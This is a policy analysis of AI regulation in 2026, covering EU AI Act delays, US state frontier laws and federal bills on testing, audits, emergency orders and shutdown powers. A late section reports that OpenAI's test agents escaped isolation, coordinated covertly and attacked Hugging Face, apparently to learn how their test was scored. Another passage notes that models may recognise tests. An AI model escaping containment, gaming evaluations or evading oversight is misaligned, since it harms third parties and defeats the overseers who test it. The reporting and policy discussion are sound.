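The EU provides the strongest evidence against relying on enacted dates. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The resulting amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, National Law Review reported, six days before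 the first duties would have applied.

For eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably, but not certainly, be postponed. Those that bet on a delay came out ahead of those that prepared early and spent money sooner than they needed to, which is a bad incentive for a legislature to create. The delay didn't affect the Commission's powers over frontier models, which took effect on the date set in 2024.

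Effective dates have moved in the United States too. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, and the amendments changed this to January 2027. California postponed its AI Transparency Act, a separate law from SB 53, before it was due to take effect in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). All these delays gave companies more time, and although such delays can waste a company's preparations, they rarely ruin a launch.

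Vague wording probably causes developers more trouble than changing dates. SB 53 requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified" but doesn't define the term. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it will decide. That is convenient for the developer, but two companies could treat the same change differently. In New York and the EU, a regulator fills such gaps, so companies are more likely to face the same rule but have to wait for guidance.

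California is trying to make coverage predictable. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the department must consider whether a developer can know it is covered before it starts training, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend changes, so developers would see the legislature debate a new threshold before it applied to them.

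The state laws are public, which is a considerable advantage over the American federal framework, because a start-up can read the same RAISE Act as OpenAI but not the same federal framework. Companies had nine months between New York's final amendments and the law's start date, and nearly 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audits. The attorney general has to sue to collect the large state penalties, so a developer can make its case to a judge before paying. The June order gives developers no comparable right to challenge the NSA's decision that their model is covered.

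But a statute makes only its own requirements predictable, so a developer can know exactly when its Californian paperwork is due and still not know whether the federal government will let it keep selling a model. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and complying with it did not protect the company from a federal export-control letter three days later. The state acts can't bind the federal government, and Congress could pre-empt them.

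## What would the bills before Congress change?

Members of Congress have proposed many bills, but none of the main ones had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced 10 November, in House committees | Compulsory access for the NSA before release |
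| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced 23 July, in House committees. Trahan is rewriting it | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July, in a House committee | Power to order a shutdown |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Outline released 19 November, bill text to follow | Safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers |
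| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (Independent), Casar (Democrat) | Introduced in both chambers in September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

### One model under the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer's bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations, working with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reported. The developer would have to do this before the model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

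Suppose the bill is law by 2028, the regulations are in force, and a developer gives the NSA access to a hypothetical model called Larch on 1 March. The first 30 days, counted from that day, end on 31 March, and an extension would run to 30 April.

| What the NSA does | When Larch can come out |
|---|---|
| Finishes on 24 March and recommends nothing | 24 March |
| Finishes on 31 March and recommends changes that take three weeks | 21 April |
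| Extends the review and misses the deadline of 30 April | 1 May |
| Extends the review, finishes on 30 April and recommends changes that take three weeks | 21 May |

Deemed clearance limits how long the review lasts but not how long a developer needs to carry out the recommendations. This is a weakness in the design because, as the last two rows show, Larch comes out sooner if the NSA misses its deadline than if it finishes on the last day. Officials running late would have a reason to send hurried recommendations on day 60, because they would otherwise lose their influence over the release.

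The regulations would also have to specify who decides whether the developer has done what the NSA asked. If the NSA retests the repaired model without a deadline, the developer again faces an open-ended wait. If the agency can recommend against release altogether, the bill creates a licence in practice.

Frequent updates would be another problem. If each new version counted as a substantial modification and each review took the full 60 days, Anthropic would have had a model under review for more than four-fifths of the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A sensible definition of "substantial" therefore matters almost as much to a developer as the deadline.

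An older Senate bill, S. 2938 from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. It would bar developers from deploying models unless they took part in the department's evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not make developers wait for a government test. Like the state laws, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would classify their developers by both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months, whereas the state laws use only revenue.

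| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Report on each new model by its release, and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Published safety framework, registration and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

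A developer has to meet both conditions to move up a level. A company that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would stay at the lowest level unless its affiliates had enough revenue. This is a serious gap because models can be dangerous before their developers sell access to them.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and any change would take at least 180 days to apply. This makes coverage very predictable. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

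The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which under the bill means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because they would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

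A verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would repair any weaknesses, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the repairs were adequate. The bill sets no direct penalty for leaving a weakness unrepaired, although regulations could require repairs. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

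Developers would also have to report incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident by itself, whereas under the state laws it counts only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this rule, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

Under a smaller provision, a developer that gave a model to trusted partners confidentially for security reasons could send its report to Commerce and wait to publish it until the wider release began.

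### Emergency orders, applied to Fable 5

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" much as California's SB 53 does, and "imminent" as present or impending.

If the act had been in force on 12 June 2026, Lutnick could have served Anthropic with a provisional order that day. He would normally have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he could have skipped this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent for it. The order would have had to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

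Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. If it had asked on 15 June, Lutnick would have had to decide by 15 July, after showing the company the information he relied on and proving that the evidence supported the order. The provisional order would have lapsed seven days after his decision, or on 27 July at the latest if he hadn't decided. To keep the restrictions in place after that, he would have had to issue a final order with a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

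The actual suspension lasted 18 days, so the act would not necessarily have shortened it. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary or an officer he chose would run the hearing, so Anthropic would have argued its case before the department that had suspended its models. But the act would have given Anthropic an explanation, conditions it could try to meet and an end date, none of which the June letter provided.

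The bill would have given mixed support to Anthropic's main argument, that weaker public models could do the same things. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

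The act would also try to stop officials from using other laws instead. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an action that broke this rule. But officials could avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as access by a foreign intelligence service, which was reportedly part of the concern about Fable 5.

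The clause would do even less about the kind of informal pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6. It covers actions that have the effect of restricting a model, so a court might apply it to a strongly worded request. But the act would only make the request unenforceable, which it already was. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with officials would probably still agree to it.

### A shutdown power and another outline

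The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. They would have 15 days to report an incident. Homeland Security would then consult the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies, and could order the company to slow its system down or switch it off. According to Broadband Breakfast, fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

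Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the OpenAI hack and the White House's restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as reasons for the bill. But the bill might not apply to the hack. It covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the hack of Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model. Congress could fix this by including internal systems, but it would also have to replace the bill's revenue test for them.

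If both bills passed as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would override any other emergency power that didn't expressly refer to section 8. Without such a reference in the Kill Switch Act, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to order a shutdown to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

House members have also proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" with due process. Rep. Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work and leave room for Utah and other states to set safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text,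 so developers can't yet plan around its deadlines or thresholds.

It shares its short name, the SAFE AI Act, with a separate proposal from Senator Mark Warner. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's proposal as a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models.

Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act think testing isn't enough. The bill would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these abilities were enough to meet the definition, the ban could cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents broke into a secured system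 in July. The case for a ban is strongest if a single failure would be irreversible, because a test can always miss something. But a ban would still require some kind of test to decide which models it covers.

### Who wants what

In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI in a blueprint titled "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". The blueprint came out in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan points out in her close reading of it, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules again on 9 September.

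Three bills before Congress would not give CAISI the job OpenAI had in mind. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA test models, the FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutdowns. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That amount is ten times CAISI's present budget. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft's safety provisions, doesn't mention CAISI.

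Anthropic has called for stronger regulation over time. In 2025 Amodei wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, Biometric Update reported. By June 2026 the company wanted a statute that let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to that proposal than Gottheimer's bill, because they must come with written reasons and a chance to reply.

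Disclosure and outside audits have wider support. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates backed these measures. Large developers already do much of this under state laws and voluntary commitments, so a federal version would require relatively little new work.

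Trade groups care most about replacing state laws with one national rule. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO union federation criticised its pre-emption of state law. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

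That number has little to do with frontier models. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The group's analysis also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects, whereas only three states have frontier safety laws.

Safety groups are divided over how much of a federal bill to accept:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to lead work on mandatory requirements and a permanent enforcement office in Commerce, according to Index.vn. Its president called the June draft's pre-emption a "generational mistake".
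- The Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its limits on state laws, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It liked the narrower pre-emption and the audits, but still wanted improvements.

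Opponents of licensing, such as the James Madison Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, have the most reason to dislike Gottheimer's bill. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June makes their fear of political misuse hard to dismiss. The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers instead of the models. It requires large developers to register or risk a fine of $10,000 a day, but officials can't refuse a registration because they dislike a model.

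### Do large firms want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

Critics suspect that OpenAI asks for compulsory testing to put its competitors at a disadvantage. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's large category spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the cost is 1.5% of its AI spending. For one that has just reached the very large category, which spends about $3.3 billion a year, it is 0.15%.

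But most start-ups would face no costs under the FRONTIER Act, because they don't train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that do would still avoid the audit if their spending fell below its threshold. The heaviest duties would apply to companies like OpenAI. The charge is therefore weak against the Act, except on fines. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, and even a few days of fines could ruin a small company.

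The charge is more convincing against compulsory testing before release. A company with several successful products can wait 60 days for the next one, while a start-up with a single model may run out of money. Gottheimer's bill also leaves coverage to regulations, and large companies can afford more lobbyists to influence them. An exemption for small companies would help but leave a gap, because small companies can also make dangerous models. A shorter queue for companies with one product, or free help with the paperwork, seems a better answer.

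OpenAI may well benefit from its proposal, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The present system also favours OpenAI, because large developers have seen the White House's secret framework and smaller ones mostly haven't. A published law would remove that advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has no model to sell, also wants CAISI at the centre of mandatory rules.

### One national rule or a federal minimum?

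Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. A single national rule, often called a "ceiling", stops states from requiring more. A federal minimum, or "floor", replaces only weaker state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

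For three years, that draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build models. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws have no end date but cover fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases and regulate how people use AI.

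The word "new" is likely to cause disputes, because a state could argue that a law already in force when Congress acts isn't new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a court would start with the text of the act. Until judges settled the matter, a cautious developer would have to comply with both federal and state law, which pre-emption is meant to prevent.

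On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of her rewrite, which would turn the clause into a minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

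| A developer's planning | Single national rule | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours everywhere | 72 hours, or less where a state requires it |
| Outside audit | One set of federal requirements | Federal requirements, plus any stricter state ones |
| New state law on the same subjects | No effect | Applies if it is more protective |
| Main legal uncertainty | Which state laws count as "new" | Which state laws are more protective |

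A single rule is clearly easier to plan around, but it could still have several enforcers, since the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules if they opted in. Every gap in the federal law would also remain until Congress acted. Congress is slow, which is a serious drawback when the models change every few months.

Under a federal minimum, a developer could usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as it already can with New York's 72-hour deadline. A state law that is stricter than the federal one in one respect and looser in another would be harder to handle. Illinois might require a more thorough audit than the federal government but accept it later in the year, and the developer would need to know whether the Illinois audit counted as more protective. Congress could reduce this problem by telling courts to compare individual duties instead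 of whole laws, or by letting one audit satisfy both governments.

For now, the minimum seems the better choice. The three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one, while the federal rules are untested. If many states passed conflicting laws, the case for a single rule would be much stronger. Neither kind of pre-emption would protect developers from sudden federal action, which has so far disrupted launches much more than state law has.

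### What the new Congress can pass

Some sponsors hoped for votes before January. In September, Obernolte wanted the FRONTIER Act to have a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the end of November. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. Crowell & Moring expected any quick action on AI to concern chip exports.

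Lau and colleagues reported that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Democrats can therefore pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them.

President Trump can then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, assuming Democrats win none of the undecided House seats. That is possible, since many of these bills have Republican sponsors, but it is a lot to expect on a subject where Trump has taken a strong position. A bill he is willing to sign is much more likely to become law.

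Whether the president signs a bill may depend on whether it pre-empts state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which suggests it wants a single rule. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, has said he would reject a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules. A compromise might replace state laws on a few narrow subjects, such as the form and timing of incident reports, and leave other state laws in place.

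Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to agree on. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI outline all include it, and Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is considering a similar requirement. Compulsory testing by the NSA will be harder to agree on, because Trump's June order rejected mandatory preclearance. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause will also be harder, because by signing it Trump would give up some of the freedom that his officials used against Anthropic.

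Democrats also have to agree among themselves. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. The current bills already divide the subject among the Energy and Commerce, Intelligence, Science and Homeland Security committees. If each committee writes its own bill, developers could have to report the same incident to the Commerce Department within three days and to the Department of Homeland Security within fifteen.

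## Why would a government bind itself to a fixed procedure?

Gottheimer's bill and the FRONTIER Act would set deadlines for officials as well as duties for developers. Those deadlines would take away some of officials' freedom to improvise, which the US government used against two companies in June 2026, so officials need a good reason to accept them.

### What the government would gain

An agency that knows when models will arrive can plan the work of its specialists, computers and secure rooms. Suppose it reviews 12 models a year, each review lasts a month, and each needs a team of 12 specialists. On average it has one model under review. But if developers submit at random times, an agency with *k* teams has more models than teams for this share of the time:

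1 − e⁻¹ × (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/*k*!)

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year.

| Teams | Specialists | Yearly staff cost | Share of time with more models than teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $4.2 million | 26% |
| 2 | 24 | $8.4 million | 8% |
| 3 | 36 | $12.6 million | 2% |

To be overloaded only 2% of the time, the agency needs three times the staff that its average workload requires. If developers booked reviews a month or two ahead, the agency could shift some dates slightly and manage with fewer people, though nobody has measured this saving for AI reviews. The team size is also a guess, and rival companies may launch closer together than they would by chance, but any service with a deadline has the same basic problem of staffing for peaks in demand.

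Developers may also share more if the law limits what officials can do with the information. Aviation provides some evidence for this. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It handed the scheme to NASA a year later, expecting people to be franker with an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to penalise the sender. People have since submitted well over a million reports.

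The evidence from AI is weaker. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, OpenAI and other companies pressed the government to keep evaluations at CAISI, a civilian body. They may have worried about how an intelligence agency would use their information, or preferred a tester that couldn't delay a launch.

Running comparable tests on many models builds a record that helps officials notice when a new model is unusual. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. Records also let outsiders check the regulator. Carpenter and colleagues could show that drug approvals bunched before deadlines only because they had dates for more than a thousand approvals.

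The US government has made its own record less useful. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some test material still appears, such as DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale AI published in October through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a public benchmark does not replace the government's findings on particular models.

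There is better evidence that written reasons help a decision survive a change of president. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a Carter-era rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the highway safety agency hadn't adequately explained the change and had to reconsider. The precedent would help a review procedure that had the force of law, but it would do little for a voluntary framework. Courts also tend to give the government more leeway when it cites national security.

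A procedure could also protect officials from lobbying inside their own government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the June decision on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but its findings had little effect. A rule that named one decision-maker and required test evidence would give those findings more weight. A president who likes to settle such disputes personally would see this as a drawback.

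### The staff, money and computers it would need

In fiscal 2026 CAISI had $10 million from Congress and about $5 million from a two-year loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. Transformer includes CAISI's loan and puts British funding at almost six times the American level. The Associated Press excludes the loan and puts it at about eight times. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the British institute, without specifying a period.

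UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to public computing systems worth over £1.5 billion, which other researchers also use. CAISI has less than a third as many staff, according to Transformer. Neither institute seems to have published how many of its people hold security clearances, so outsiders can't tell how many could work on a classified test.

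CAISI isn't growing either. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. Employees must be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

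Money alone wouldn't get an agency more evaluators quickly. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and the security clearance process isn't designed to bring in many outsiders during a crisis. The government can appoint consultants, but they can't legally do work that regular employees already do. If Congress gave an agency 90 days to start compulsory reviews, the deadline could pass before any new evaluators started work.

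A legal duty to test every covered model on time would therefore require far more money than CAISI has. In the example above, three teams of evaluators would cost more than its appropriation, not counting computing, new tests, managers, or lawyers to handle appeals. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. Neither estimate was meant to cover a legal duty with deadlines, so $26 million is probably too little for one.

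The proposed funding is nearer the lower figure. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* proposes raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. H.R. 9363, a bill, would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios that the centre really needed closer to $100 million.

Computing could cost more than these budgets allow. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can underestimate a model's cyber skills and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of its $84 million budget. A law could make developers pay for the computing, but the agency should decide how much computing a test needs, since a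 developer would benefit from a cheap test that missed something.

Other agencies could help CAISI with testing. The NSA has many more cyber specialists, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and classified facilities. But CISA, which shares responsibility for the order's classified benchmark, lost about a third of its staff in a year, Horizon reports. All of these bodies have other work, so a law that set a deadline would have to specify which of them must lend staff and when. A sensible approach would be to begin with the few most capable models and add others as CAISI hired more people.

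### What a fixed procedure would cost

A new danger might not fit the grounds officials wrote down. Section 3 of the June order deals only with cyber skills, yet some experts, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, expect AI to have similarly far-reaching effects on biology. Horizon notes that many others are sceptical. A clause covering "comparable dangers" would allow for unforeseen ones but make the procedure less predictable.

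But the US government was unprepared in April 2026, even though no fixed procedure constrained it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and CISA still had no access to the model weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress. Officials had not prepared a procedure for getting the model to the right agency.

Tests also become outdated. The software that runs them may last for years, but the tasks need replacing much sooner. METR's tasks, for example, already couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute for Progress expects that evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic for the most capable models.

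Some developers will aim only to pass the tests. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test and clean up the exhaust during it. Some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the American limit. After the fraud came to light in 2015, US regulators said they would add road tests without telling carmakers what those tests involved. An AI agency could similarly fix the subjects, the dates and the developer's rights while keeping some tests unannounced. Unannounced tests matter more for AI because a model may recognise a test even if its developer never intended it to.

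Sunset clauses and scheduled revisions are two common ways for legislatures to keep rules up to date. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces lawmakers to reconsider outdated rules, but a deadlocked legislature can also let good rules lapse, and developers can't plan much beyond the expiry date. Scheduled revisions, say every six months, are easier to plan around, but a revision due in June would come too late for a model released in April.

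Delegated technical rules seem the best of these options. The legislature would fix the deadlines and rights, and an agency would change the tests. But American agencies often take more than a year to make a binding rule, because they have to publish a draft and answer comments. Congress could allow a faster process for tests, but it would have to say so clearly, since the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Delegation also gives more power to officials whom the president may be able to replace.

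### When someone finds a serious weakness after release

Suppose a model passes its review and millions of people start using it. Two months later, a researcher finds a way to make it write working attacks on hospital systems. Officials don't know whether criminals have found the same method, and the developer thinks the researcher is exaggerating. Patients may die if officials wait, but suspending the model at once may interrupt thousands of businesses over a problem that a filter could have fixed the same day.

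A government could prepare for this with a procedure along these lines:

1. **Grounds.** A named official finds in writing that the weakness makes a listed kind of serious harm likely, and that it adds to what attackers can already do. A second team reproduces the result, before the order if possible and otherwise within 48 hours.
2. **Evidence.** The developer gets enough detail to reproduce the weakness when the order arrives. If some of the evidence is secret, officials show it to staff with clearances.
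3. **Restriction.** Officials choose the narrowest measure that will work, such as blocking one kind of request, switching off one function or limiting access to verified customers. They suspend the whole model only if they can explain why nothing less would do.
4. **Time limit.** The order ends after 14 days unless someone outside the agency that issued it approves an extension.
5. **Restoration.** The order states which test the repaired model has to pass, and the agency runs that test within three working days of receiving it.
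6. **Appeal.** An independent panel decides within five days whether the emergency was real, and considers the rest of the case afterwards.

The numbers are debatable, but Anthropic had none of these protections when it suspended Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders include several of them, but not the independent panel.

The restriction is the hardest part to design. A filter that blocks one wording of a harmful request may miss another, and officials and the developer could easily spend the first day arguing about whether a narrow measure is enough. It would be safer to let officials start with a broad restriction for 48 hours, then require them to narrow it or justify keeping it. No restriction works well once a model's weights are published, because existing copies would stay in use.

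Aviation has faced the same tension for decades. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate held by a pilot, an airline or a manufacturer. Normally, the holder gets a chance to answer first, and an appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can make the order take effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board has five days to rule. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of the FAA declaring the emergency, and the holder can then go to a federal court.

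The quick outside review in the proposed AI procedure comes from this system. The procedure adds an end date because an aviation emergency order can stay in force throughout the appeal. Quick review may be harder for AI, since the Board has long experience with aviation cases and no comparable body exists for frontier models.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a narrow measure. After a MAX crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. The agency estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Three days later, the FAA used a separate emergency power to ground every MAX in the United States, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

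The FAA had written procedures and skilled staff, and it still chose a measure that didn't work. An AI law should therefore put more weight on "effective" than on "narrowest", particularly when lives are at risk. The long grounding of the 737 MAX also shows that a good procedure can't guarantee a quick return to service, because some faults take a long time to repair. But it can give the developer a list of what to fix, as the FAA did when it let the MAX fly again.

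### Harm before anyone asks to release a model

None of this would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents' cyber skills internally when the agents broke out of the test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

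At that stage OpenAI wasn't seeking permission to release the model, so there was no release decision to review. Obernolte told the House committee that the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. More money might help CAISI examine models earlier, and by May it had already evaluated some that remained unreleased, according to NIST. But a bigger budget for release reviews wouldn't have made OpenAI's test environment more secure.

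Government testers can also learn from the attack, since they too run dangerous cyber tests, often on models with their safeguards removed. A duty to test more models would mean more of these tests. An agency would need well-isolated computers and people watching them before it accepted its first model.

Britain's 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Such a unit could limit the damage from an incident and help others learn from it, but it would usually step in after the agents had escaped.

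Preventing an escape requires checks during development, and some of these would make launches much harder to plan. Suppose a developer builds six internal versions of a model before a release. If it has to wait ten days for approval to use each version, and can't do other useful work in the meantime, it loses 60 days. That is twice the government's maximum period of access under the June order. Researchers also change their plans as results come in, so they couldn't book these reviews far ahead. A regulator might spend most of its time reviewing versions that the developer abandons a week later.

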